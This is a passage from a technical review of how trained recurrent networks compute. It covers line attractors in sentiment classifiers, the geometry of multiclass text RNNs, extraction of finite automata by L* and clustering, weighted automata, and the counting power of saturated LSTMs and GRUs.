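Line attractors also appear in networks that read ordinary text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to judge whether a review is positive or negative. They used 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For comparison, they trained a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a score and adds the scores regardless of word order. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that each model judged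 correctly.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Simple recurrent network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update-gate network | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| Gated recurrent units | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) examined the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews in most detail. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance of its hidden states. The hidden states of an untrained LSTM on the same reviews spread over many more directions, so the low dimensionality came from training. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 fixed or slow points. These lay along a curve that ran in the direction of the output weights, so moving along it changed the predicted sentiment. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants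 of about 100. Since an average Yelp review has about 175 words, only a few directions could carry information from the beginning of a review to the end.

They then computed each word's effect on the hidden state and projected it onto the left eigenvector. At all the fixed points, the projection was large for positive words, large with the opposite sign for negative words and near zero for neutral ones. The right eigenvector lay along the curve, so each positive or negative word moves the state a step along the curve, and neutral words leave the state almost where it was. The other architectures and data sets gave nearly the same results, although the simple recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

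A bag-of-words model also adds up word scores. On IMDB it beat all four networks, so the line attractor may fully explain how they work there. On Yelp the three gated networks beat it by up to 2.5 points, which a mechanism that ignores word order cannot explain.

### What "not" does to the hidden state

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, traced this advantage to word order. When they shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews, the accuracy of their best network, which used gated recurrent units, fell by about 4 points, to nearly that of the bag-of-words model.

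They first trained networks on a toy language in which words had scores from −2 to 2. One modifier, like "extremely", doubled the score of the next word, and another, like "not", reversed the scores of the next four. Ordinary words moved the hidden state along the line attractor, while modifiers pushed it off the line. A network's response to a word depends on its current state, so a word read while the state is off the line moves it by a different amount or in the opposite direction. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four after "not", matching the number of words each modified.

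In the Yelp network, they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the response to the next word. Words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" had large effects, as did less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation among the states that these words produced, with negations on one side and intensifiers on the other. The average time constants along these directions were 2.6 and 4.3 words, so about 15% and 31% of the effect remained after five words.

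Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested whether the network needed these directions by removing them from the hidden state at every step. The network still added up word scores, but "not" and "extremely" lost their effect, and accuracy fell by as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing randomly chosen directions made almost no difference.

They also added the mechanism to a bag-of-words model. In the new model, some words change the scores of later words, with an effect that fades exponentially, and the beginnings and ends of reviews get extra weight. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, which closed about 90% of the gap to the recurrent network. The intervention shows that the network depends on these directions, and the accuracy gain shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to account for most of the network's advantage over the original bag-of-words model.

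The network gave extra weight to the beginnings of reviews because its learned starting state lay off the line and acted like an intensifier. Removing this effect lowered accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, or 68 test reviews.

### More than two classes

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, asked what replaces the line attractor when there are more than two classes. They started with an artificial language that has one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. The correct class of a text is the one whose evidence word appears most often.

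The hidden states of a network with three classes filled a flat triangle, with more than 97% of their variance in two dimensions, although the researchers had expected the network to keep three totals. Each evidence word moved the state towards the corner for its class, and the network chose the class whose corner was nearest to the final state. Two dimensions are enough because adding one evidence word for each class to a text never changes the answer, so only the differences between the totals matter. N classes need N − 1 dimensions, and the slow points form a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

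The hidden states of networks trained to sort news articles into three classes also formed a triangle, although a less regular one. The word "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner. Only two eigenvalues at each slow point were close enough to 1 to retain information over the length of an average article, which is the number needed to store a position in two dimensions.

The number of dimensions depends on how the classes relate. For star ratings from one to five, the slow points formed a plane instead of a four-dimensional shape. When a text could have several labels at once, as in tagging emotions, they formed something like a cube with one dimension per label. Aitken and colleagues predicted these shapes from a table of how often each word occurs in each class. They reduced the table to the few dimensions that capture most of its variation, and the networks used about the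 same number. The prediction is approximate because strong regularization, a penalty on large weights during training, can remove dimensions and weak regularization can add them.

### Reusing the same dynamics across tasks

The networks described so far were each trained on a single task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained networks on many tasks at once and found that the networks reused the same dynamical structures, or "motifs", in different tasks and in different periods of a task.

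The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) includes a version of this set-up with 15 tasks. One group of inputs indicates the current task, four noisy inputs carry the stimuli, and another input signals when to respond. Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each period of a trial, so one can search for fixed points in each period separately.

Two tasks in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* (2024) illustrate why a network can reuse a mechanism across tasks. In one, the network must remember an angle after the stimulus disappears and then report it. In the other, it must report the opposite direction. A ring of slow points, one for each angle, could store the angle in both tasks, and only how the network reads it out would have to change.

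### One task, several solutions

Maheswaranathan and Williams had found the same arrangement of fixed points in networks with very different architectures. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found much more variety, even among networks that differed only in size and random starting weights.

Their simplest example has two units and four weights. The state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) after ten units of time. They trained 10,000 such networks and found three kinds of solution, which all solved the task but behaved differently after the ten units of time. Some had a stable fixed point near the target, some had a limit cycle that passed close to it, and in others the state passed through the target on its way back to zero. Some solutions formed a continuous family in weight space, and others lay in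 separate regions that gradient descent could not leave.

They then trained 400 simple recurrent networks with 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one, the network receives two pulses, "Ready" and "Set", 20 to 50 steps apart, and must produce its own pulse the same interval after "Set". Some networks used separate regions of the state space for measuring and reproducing the interval. Others used a single path leading to the output pulse, and "Set" moved the state to a point on that path from which reaching the output took the right amount of time. When "Set" is omitted, which never happened in training, networks of the second kind still eventually produce their output, unlike those of the first.

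Fixed points are of limited use for such tasks, since the network computes while its state is moving. Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a graph. Each node is a region of the state space in which the output is the same and the inputs have the same consequences, and the arrows show what happens after each input or after none. The graph is close to an automaton, and merging states resembles minimizing one. Four graphs covered 93% of the 400 networks trained on the interval task. Networks with gated recurrent units most often learned a solution that none of the 400 simple recurrent networks had learned.

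On the context-dependent task of Mante and colleagues, by contrast, the networks differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues suspect that a task allows fewer solutions if it requires an informative output throughout the trial rather than only at the end. If they are right, agreement between networks on such a task reflects the task more than any general property of recurrent networks, and is a weak reason to expect the same mechanism in a brain.

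### Discrete states without separate attractors

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, found that trained recurrent networks did not imitate a hidden Markov model by having a stable fixed point for each of the model's internal states and letting noise push the network from one to another, although that would be a natural way to do it.

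The networks had rectified linear units and received only random noise as input. The simplest target was a model with two states, each of which almost always emits its own symbol, and a 5% chance of switching states at each step. Training compared batches of a network's output sequences with batches from the target model, since a random process has no single correct output.

Without noise, the state of the trained network settled at the same fixed point from every random starting state tested. With noise, it moved around a closed orbit, lingering in two slow regions, each corresponding to one of the symbols, and passing quickly between them. A fixed-point search with the input set to zero would have found one point and missed both slow regions, because the noise creates the orbit.

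Torre and colleagues traced the switching to six of the 150 units, which they call "kick neurons", in two groups of three. While the state is in a slow region, the kick neurons that could move it out are silent because their total input is far below zero. Larger groups of units accumulate the noise until it lifts the input to these kick neurons above zero, and they then drive the state to the other region. The state stayed in its current region when Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons or cut off the noise that reached them, but interfering with other units did not stop the switching. Doubling the activity of the kick neurons made the state overshoot the other region.

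The slow regions do not match the states of the target model one for one. For targets with three, four or five states in a row, where neighbouring states differ only in how often they emit each symbol, the networks formed no extra slow regions along the orbit. They represented the finer differences by changing how the output weights lined up with the orbit. For targets whose states were connected in a loop, or where every state was connected to every other, the networks combined several orbits. Counting clusters of hidden states would give the wrong number of states for some of these targets.

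The networks may not switch as randomly as a hidden Markov model does. In the two-state model, the chance of switching is 5% at every step, no matter how long the current state has lasted. A network that accumulates noise until it reaches a threshold should switch at more regular intervals, and Torre and colleagues call the switching "quasi-periodic". They checked the networks with four statistics. Three were how often each symbol occurs, how often the output changes and which symbol follows which, and a clock that switched exactly every 20 steps would match the two-state model on all of them. Only the fourth, the distance between whole output sequences and their closest counterparts from the target model, could detect the difference.

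## The return of automaton extraction, 2017–2026

Fixed points are less informative for networks that read strings, because the input changes at every step. An automaton is often easier to read and check, but by 2017 the 1992 grid method could rarely extract one. Researchers had moved from networks with a few hidden units to LSTMs and gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks with hundreds or thousands. A two-layer LSTM with 100 units per layer carries 400 numbers from step to step, and dividing the range of each in half gives 2⁴⁰⁰ grid cells, or about 10¹²⁰. Almost every string then falls in its own cell, so the search keeps growing.

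In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) avoided this problem by learning an automaton from the network's accept and reject decisions. They used the hidden states only to look for errors in that automaton.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Their method uses L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown regular language from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

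L* keeps the labels in an observation table. Each row stands for the beginning of a string and each column for an ending, and the entry records whether the language contains the beginning followed by the ending. If two beginnings have different rows, they must lead to different states, because some ending gives a string in the language when added to one but not when added to the other.

For parity, the table starts with the empty string ε as its only beginning and its only ending. L* then extends the beginning by each symbol. The string 0 has the same row as ε, but 1 has a new one, so 1 becomes a second state and L* extends it too:

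| Beginning | Followed by ε | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | state "even" |
| 1 | reject | state "odd" |
| 0 | accept | from "even", a 0 leads to "even" |
| 10 | reject | from "odd", a 0 leads to "odd" |
| 11 | accept | from "odd", a 1 leads to "even" |

Every extension now matches one of the two states, so the table gives a complete automaton. L* submits it, and it is correct.

L* can learn parity without a counterexample, but most languages require one. An example is the language of strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. When ε is the only ending, 1 and 11 both have the row "reject", so L* treats them as one state and proposes an automaton that rejects every string containing a 1. The string 111 is a counterexample. L* uses it to add the ending 1, which distinguishes 1 from 11 because 111 is in the language and 11 is not. The table now has three different rows,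 which give the correct automaton.

### Checking each proposal against the hidden states

The network itself can answer membership queries, since it classifies any string. Equivalence queries are the difficulty, because an exact comparison of a network with an automaton is probably intractable. Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a partition of the state space that starts as a single cell:

1. Explore the network's hidden states breadth-first, as in the grid method, and follow the proposed automaton along the same strings.
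2. If the network and the automaton disagree on a string, return that string as a counterexample.
3. If two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the automaton, find an ending that the automaton accepts after one string and rejects after the other. Run the network on both extended strings.
4. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either of them, return that string as a counterexample.
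5. Otherwise the cell is too coarse, because it contains hidden states with different futures. Split it and start the exploration again.
6. If the exploration ends without a conflict, approve the automaton. If time runs out first, return the last automaton that L* proposed.

The first split divides the space along the ten units on which the conflicting hidden states differ most, giving up to 1,024 cells. Each later split adds one cell, with a curved boundary fitted by a support vector machine classifier. The number of cells therefore does not depend on the network's size.

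The one-unit parity network with gain 2 illustrates the check. Its state starts at 0.5. A 0 takes it to 0.76, which is in the same cell, and the automaton stays in "even". A 1 instead takes it to −0.76, also in the same cell, but the automaton moves to "odd". The network and the automaton both accept the empty string and reject 1, so the error is in the partition. The method splits the range at about −0.07, explores again, finds no conflict and accepts the automaton.

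With gain 0.9 and the output threshold at 0.01, the method makes the same mistake as the grid method. It stops exploring after two symbols and approves the parity automaton. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that approval does not guarantee equivalence. But L* adds a state only when the network classifies two extended strings differently, so the automaton can have fewer states than the network's language requires, but never more.

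The extracted automaton describes the network's input-output behaviour. The partition gives some information about the network's hidden states, but Weiss and colleagues discard it because automata built from it were often less accurate.

### Errors in networks with perfect scores

They trained a two-layer GRU network with 100 units per layer on each of Tomita's seven languages and extracted the correct automaton every time, in under two seconds. They then trained LSTM and GRU networks on 54 random languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, the method extracted the target automaton in 36 cases. Most of the other automata agreed with their networks on over 99% of test strings, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long. In one case the method stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton for a language that needed five states.

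The grid method did not finish within 1,000 seconds on any of the networks in the main experiments, even with only two intervals per unit. Its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

A harder test used balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them. Since this language is not regular, each automaton that L* proposed handled nesting only up to some fixed depth. Nearly every counterexample raised that depth by one. Within 400 seconds the method reached depth 8 for both a GRU and an LSTM network. When Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, they reached depths 2 and 3. The GRU network had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly, but the next-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that it accepted.

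They found similar errors in three more networks, each with perfect scores on 20,000 or 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings:

| Language | Network | A string it wrongly accepts | Automaton after 400 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple email addresses | LSTM | 25.net | none that represents the network |
| the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between | LSTM | aca11 | 118 states |
| lists in the JSON data format | GRU | [S, | 441 states |

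For the second language, L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds, and finding a string on which the network differed from that automaton took another 85 seconds. An ordinary test set comes from the same generator as the training strings and rarely contains such strings.

The method's main weakness is that L* treats every answer from the network as part of the language to be learned, so if the network makes scattered mistakes, the automaton adds states to reproduce them. For the email network, the automaton reached 134 states after about three minutes, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

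### Clustering with a majority vote

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, kept the older approach of clustering hidden states. They trained second-order networks on Tomita's languages, recorded the hidden states on test strings and grouped them into K clusters. For each cluster and symbol they kept only the most frequent next cluster, then minimized the resulting automaton. With fewer than about six clusters, the clustering was poor and varied a lot with K, while using many more brought little improvement. Network size and training time strongly affected the networks' accuracy on long strings but had only a limited effect on extraction. As in Omlin and Giles's experiments, some automata were more accurate on long strings than the networks they were extracted from, including some that were not the correct automaton.

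Wang and colleagues also varied the networks' initial hidden states at random, found that extraction hardly changed, and presented this as a reply to Kolen. The experiment addresses a different problem, because they trained a new network for each initial state, whereas Kolen's objection was that neighbouring hidden states can separate within one trained network. The majority vote would also hide such separation. If 60% of the hidden states in a cluster move to one cluster and 40% to another, the automaton contains only the first transition.

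In *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues (2017) looked for such conflicts in simple recurrent networks and found none. They used the smallest K for which the automaton agreed with the network on more than 99% of strings. On a toy grammar of English word classes, the automaton was 99.6% accurate, but both it and the network accepted "The the boy stands". They suggested using an automaton's errors to generate more training strings.

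In several of their networks, the hidden state returned to exactly the values it had taken earlier in the string. This surprised them, because two random vectors almost never coincide. An attracting cycle would explain the repetition. In the parity network with gain 2, the distance to the cycle shrinks to about a sixth at each step, so after about ten steps it is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

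### State merging and the effect of further training

Merrill and Tsilivis wanted a method that needs neither equivalence queries nor a number of clusters chosen in advance. Theirs starts with an automaton that is far too large:

1. Run the network on a few hundred short strings. Record the hidden state and the network's decision after every prefix.
2. Build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for each prefix. It reproduces the recorded decisions but accepts no other strings.
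3. Merge two states if the network made the same decision at both and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.99.
4. Minimize the result.

Merging a state with one of its own ancestors in the tree creates a loop, which lets the automaton generalize to longer strings. The second condition in step 3 makes the method depend on the network's hidden states as well as its decisions, but cosine similarity ignores the length of the hidden-state vectors. In a one-unit network it compares only signs, so 0.5 and 0.005 count as the same state whenever the network accepts at both.

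Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on simple recurrent networks with 100 units that classified Tomita's languages perfectly. With 300 strings, it found the correct automaton for languages 1 to 6 in all five runs. For language 7, it found the correct automaton in three of the five runs and averaged 99.6% accuracy. Clustering with a majority vote did equally well on the first six languages but reached only 57% accuracy on the seventh.

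The networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes through the training data, but extraction became easier as training continued. For language 6, extracting a correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20 passes than after two. For the first six languages, the number of states left after merging, but before minimization, also tended to fall over the extra passes, though it sometimes rose suddenly. Merrill and Tsilivis conclude that training itself merges hidden states that stand for the same automaton state. They suspect that this happens because the weights grow, which pushes units towards the extremes of their range. Van Rossem and Saxe later observed such mergers directly.

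### How much the result varies between training runs

On perfect or nearly perfect networks, L*, state merging and clustering all found the correct automata for the first six Tomita languages. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) compared L* with clustering on networks that were often imperfect. Dave, Giles and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks of four types on Tomita's languages and on balanced brackets with two, three, six and eight kinds of bracket, using ten random starts for each setting. Most of the networks were much smaller than those of Weiss and colleagues, with only a few hidden units per automaton state.

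On Tomita's languages the two approaches gave similarly accurate automata, but L* gave larger ones. For language 5, which needs four states, the largest L* automata had over 200 states, while clustering usually gave fewer than ten. The gap widened when training stopped as soon as a network passed 85% accuracy, and L* then failed to extract valid automata from LSTM and GRU networks for languages 3 and 7. On brackets, the accuracy of L* automata from GRU networks had a standard deviation of 16% to 22% between runs, compared with 5% to 15% for clustering in general. Second-order networks gave the most stable results with either method, varying by 0.5% to 3%.

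Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is more stable than L*, but their test partly favours clustering, because they used it to extract five automata of increasing size from each network and kept the one that did best on validation strings. They also scored automata on how well they recognized the target language, not on how well they matched the network. If a network is only 85% correct, a small automaton that gets the language right describes the network poorly, and one with 200 states may describe it better. This does not explain all of L*'s poor scores, though. Some of its automata for bracket languages did worse than guessing, even though LSTM and GRU networks easily learned these languages almost perfectly, so those automata did not describe the networks either.

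Clustering is therefore the better choice for recovering the target language from an imperfect network. Finding out what the network itself accepts requires queries and enough time to run them.

### Groups of automaton states

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, instead started with the smallest automaton for a language and looked for its states inside a trained network. For each of about 500 random regular languages, with automata of up to 14 states, they trained a network on 1,000 strings. They then trained a decoder to predict the automaton's current state from the network's hidden state.

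Linear decoders did as well as more flexible ones, but neither did very well, and accuracy fell as the automata grew. Michalenko and colleagues therefore merged automaton states into groups. They tried every pair, merged the one that most improved the decoder, and repeated this until two groups were left. Fewer groups are always easier to predict, so they compared the result with random merging. A few of the chosen mergers were usually enough for 90% accuracy, while random merging needed many more. The groups were also mostly consistent with the automaton's transitions. When the automaton moved the decoded state forward by one symbol, the new state was usually in the group decoded from the next hidden state.

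In a language of simple email addresses, the first two states to merge were ones in which the automaton reads any run of the letters a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the merged states represented the same position in the string.

Such groups probably mean that the network has not fully learned the language. In the smallest automaton for a language, any two states give different answers on some continuation, so a network that reaches the same hidden state for both must get one of those answers wrong. Merging the parity automaton's two states, for example, leaves an automaton that accepts everything. A network that treated the letters before and after the @ alike could well accept an address without an @, which is the mistake Weiss and colleagues found in their email network. Alternatively, the network may store the difference between the states in a form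 that the decoders miss.

Decoding provides direct evidence about hidden states, which queries cannot, but it works only when the researcher already knows the automaton. Michalenko and colleagues also did not compare their networks with untrained ones, whose hidden states already encode the most recent symbols.

### Finite machines for control policies

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extended extraction to networks that choose actions, such as moves in a video game. The matching automaton is a Moore machine, which has an action for each state instead of accepting or rejecting. Game images are not symbols from a fixed alphabet, so the method has to discretize the inputs as well as the memory:

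1. Train a recurrent network to play the game, and record its hidden states and image features.
2. Train two small networks to compress these vectors into codes and reconstruct them. Each entry of a code is −1, 0 or +1.
3. Insert the two compressors into the original network, so that memory and input must pass through the codes at every step.
4. If performance drops, train the combined network further to reproduce the original network's action probabilities.
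5. Run it, list the codes that occur, record the transitions between them and minimize the machine.

Training uses a substitute gradient for the rounding in step 2, as Zeng and colleagues had done for their hard thresholds. The unit before the rounding computes 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat at zero and so makes it easier to produce the value 0.

On six Atari games, the results with the best-scoring code sizes were as follows.

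| Game | Original score | Score with codes | States before minimization | States after | Input symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |

In the Pong machine, each input symbol leads to the same state whatever the current state, so the policy uses no memory. The Bowling machine has a single input symbol, so it ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of moves that ends in a loop. Koul and colleagues point out that this structure is hard to see by watching the policy play. The Freeway policy always moves up.

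The states of these machines are real states of a running network, but that network has compressors added and often altered weights. These changes hardly matter for Pong, Freeway and Bowling. In Breakout the score fell by almost half, partly because the new network did not press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The small size of some machines should also be interpreted cautiously, because a minimization method for incomplete tables can treat blank entries in whatever way gives the fewest states. Before minimization, the Breakout table has 1,898 states and 1,874 input symbols, or about 3.6 million entries, and recorded games probably fill few of them. The minimized machines scored as well as the networks with compressors, but Koul and colleagues used deterministic versions of the games, where repeating familiar situations may be enough to score well.

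### Weighted automata

Accept-or-reject automata also suit language models poorly, since these output probabilities. A weighted automaton assigns a number to each string. It has a start vector α, a matrix A for each symbol and a final vector β, and the value of the string x₁…xₙ is

f(x₁…xₙ) = α Aₓ₁ ⋯ Aₓₙ β

For example, an automaton with a two-number state can count the 1s in a string. The start vector is (1, 0). Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 adds the first number to the second. After k 1s the state is (1, k), and β reads out the second number.

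Researchers can find such an automaton by building a table like that of L*, with the network's numerical outputs as entries. Counting gives infinitely many different rows, so L* would never finish, but every row is a weighted sum of just two others, so two dimensions are enough. Spectral methods find this number, the rank of the table, by matrix factorization. Michalenko and colleagues cite Ayache and colleagues (2018), who extracted weighted automata from recurrent networks in this way, and Merrill and Tsilivis cite Lacroce and colleagues (2021), who later applied the method to language modelling. If the table contains only outputs, the method describes only input-output behaviour. The one exception, which Michalenko and colleagues credit to Rabusseau and colleagues, is a second-order network without a squashing function. Such a network is itself equivalent to a weighted automaton, so describing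 its behaviour also describes its internal computation.

### Transformers

Membership queries also work on transformers because they need only the network's decisions. The partition used by Weiss and colleagues does not carry over directly, because it relies on the current vector and the next symbol determining the next vector. In a transformer, the next activations also depend on the activations at all earlier positions.

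*Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method that treats a text-generating transformer as a black box, approximates its behaviour with a deterministic automaton whose states are continuous, and converts that into a finite automaton. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), which studies machines that turn one string into another, cites the 1992 extraction work and Adriaensen and Maene's *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (2024).

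*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses decoding instead. It trains transformers to predict the next symbol in three regular languages, then trains a linear classifier to read the automaton's state from the combined outputs of all layers. The transformers predicted perfectly on two of the languages. On the third, their accuracy never exceeded 98.3%, and the activations for different automaton states overlapped. This agrees with the argument about Michalenko and colleagues' groups, that a network which mixes automaton states should also make mistakes.

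## Saturated networks, counters and finite precision, 2018–2026

Siegelmann and Sontag stored a stack in a single number, which can hold only about 15 symbols in 32-bit arithmetic, as Weiss and colleagues noted in 2018. Their proof also lets the network keep computing after the string ends, whereas networks in practice take one step per symbol. Weiss and colleagues therefore asked what each type of network can recognize with limited precision and one step per symbol.

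If precision is strictly finite, the differences in computational power between types of recurrent network disappear. A network that carries 100 numbers of 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰ hidden states, so it is a finite automaton. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognize exactly the regular languages. Its construction uses ReLU units, which Weiss and colleagues list among those that can count. The results are compatible because Weiss and colleagues consider how efficiently a network uses its precision. A 32-bit floating-point counter that increases in steps of 1 is exact up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, and each additional bit of precision doubles that range.

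The definition in Merrill's *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) allows each number about log n bits on strings of length n. A tanh unit could still store n different values between −1 and 1 under that limit, so Merrill also saturates the units, driving their outputs to their extreme values.

### Scaling the weights towards infinity

Take a network with weights θ, and let p_θ(x) be the probability it gives that the string x belongs to the language. Now multiply all the weights and biases by the same number N. The network asymptotically accepts a language if, for every string x,

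p_Nθ(x) → 1 as N → ∞ if x is in the language, and p_Nθ(x) → 0 if not.

As N grows, every squashing function turns into a step. Later papers call the limit the saturated network.

For the one-unit parity network, scaling changes the input maps to x → tanh(Ngx) and x → tanh(−Ngx). In the limit, the unit is at 1 or −1 after the first symbol. After that, a 0 leaves it unchanged and a 1 flips its sign, so the network is the two-state parity automaton. Larger networks of tanh units also become finite automata in the limit, because each unit takes only two values, like McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons. Conversely, Merrill shows that a simple recurrent network can reproduce any finite automaton in the limit. Simple recurrent networks therefore asymptotically accept exactly the regular languages. The same holds for GRU networks, because a gate at 0 or 1 makes each unit keep its old value or replace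 it with −1 or 1.

An LSTM's memory cell behaves differently because no squashing function acts on the stored value. Its update is

c → f·c + i·u

where the forget gate f and the input gate i are logistic units and u is a tanh unit. In the limit f and i are 0 or 1 and u is −1 or 1, so the cell keeps or erases its value and then adds −1, 0 or 1. After n symbols it can hold any whole number from −n to n.

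To see how fast a real cell approaches this limit, suppose both gates equal logistic(4N), and u is tanh(2N) for an a and tanh(−2N) for a b.

| N | Forget gate | c after 100 a's | c after 100 a's and 100 b's | Largest n at which aⁿbⁿ ends within 0.5 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 44.1 | −36.9 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 98.3 | −3.2 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.999994 | 99.97 | −0.06 | 285 |
| limit | 1 | 100 | 0 | no limit |

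No finite N makes this counter correct for every n, because a counter has no attractors and its errors add up. The parity network is correct on strings of any length if its gain Ng is above 1, because its attractors then remove small errors. Omlin and Giles proved the same for their large-weight construction. Merrill's definition does not distinguish the counter from the parity network, since it allows a different N for every string.

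A network's saturated version can also behave differently from the original. The parity network with gain 0.9 and threshold 0.01 rejects every string of 35 or more symbols, but its saturated version is the correct parity automaton.

### Which networks can count

Weiss and colleagues reached the same division by examining the update formulas. An LSTM can count with its gates at 0 or 1, and training can approach those values by making weights large. A ReLU network can count with two units, one that rises with every a and one with every b, and an output that compares them, but ReLU networks are hard to train because their gradients tend to explode. A tanh unit can count only while its steps fit inside its range, and steps small enough for the training strings soon exceed that range on longer ones. A GRU averages its old value with a new one between −1 and 1, so it has the same limit.

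They then trained ten-unit LSTM and GRU networks to accept or reject whole strings. The last two columns give accuracy on 1,000 strings whose counts were equal or nearly equal.

| Language | Largest n in training | LSTM | GRU | LSTM accuracy | GRU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | correct up to n = 256 | accepts one b too many from n = 39 | 100% | 87.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 50 | correct up to n = 100 | accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² | 98.6% | 86.9% |

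In plots of the LSTM's cells, one cell rose with the a's and fell with the b's, while the GRU had no recognizable counter. Beyond n = 256 the LSTM rejected aⁿbⁿ and for a while accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ instead. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to gates that do not fully saturate, which makes the counter's increments and decrements slightly unequal.

The GRU made mistakes inside its training range even though training continued until each network scored 100% on held-out strings. The strings to be rejected in that set had counts chosen independently of each other. With counts up to 100, only about one pair in 50 differs by exactly 1, so the held-out strings hardly tested exact counting.

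### A hierarchy of saturated networks

An LSTM's gates can also depend on its own count. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) uses this to distinguish the LSTM from the quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN), a faster relative whose gates depend only on the last few input symbols. In both, the number of reachable states can grow as a power of the string length, whereas saturated simple recurrent networks and GRUs have a fixed number.

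A counter that goes up with every a and down with every b, but stops at zero, ends at max(i − j, 0) after i a's followed by j b's. In a table of these values with a row for each i and a column for each j, every new row is linearly independent of the earlier ones. The table therefore has infinite rank, and no weighted automaton can compute the function. An LSTM can compute it by closing its input gate when a b arrives and the count is zero. A saturated QRNN cannot, because weighted automata can compute everything it stores.

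The difference affects which languages the networks recognize. For example, the language of strings that begin with aⁿbⁿ for some n above 0 and continue in any way contains abba but not baba. A QRNN whose gates depend only on the current symbol performs the same updates on both strings, in a different order. Order matters only if some symbol resets a counter, and since both strings end in ba, any such reset erases the difference. The QRNN therefore reaches the same state after both strings, and no output layer can separate them. The same argument applies to QRNNs with longer windows, using longer strings.

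| Saturated network | Recognizes aⁿbⁿ | Recognizes aⁿbⁿ followed by anything |
|---|---|---|
| simple recurrent, GRU | no | no |
| QRNN with one layer | only with a two-layer output | no |
| QRNN with two layers | yes | yes, if the empty string also counts |
| LSTM | yes | yes |

A weighted automaton can store more than any of these networks. It can read a binary string and hold its numerical value, which grows exponentially with the string's length, while an LSTM's cell can grow by at most 1 per symbol. But weighted automata cannot compute the counter that stops at zero, so the hierarchy has no single ranking from weak to strong.

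The LSTM also goes slightly beyond the textbook counter machine, which can only test whether a counter is zero. For example, *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) notes that a saturated LSTM can test whether a counter is at most 5.

### Tests on strings longer than those in training

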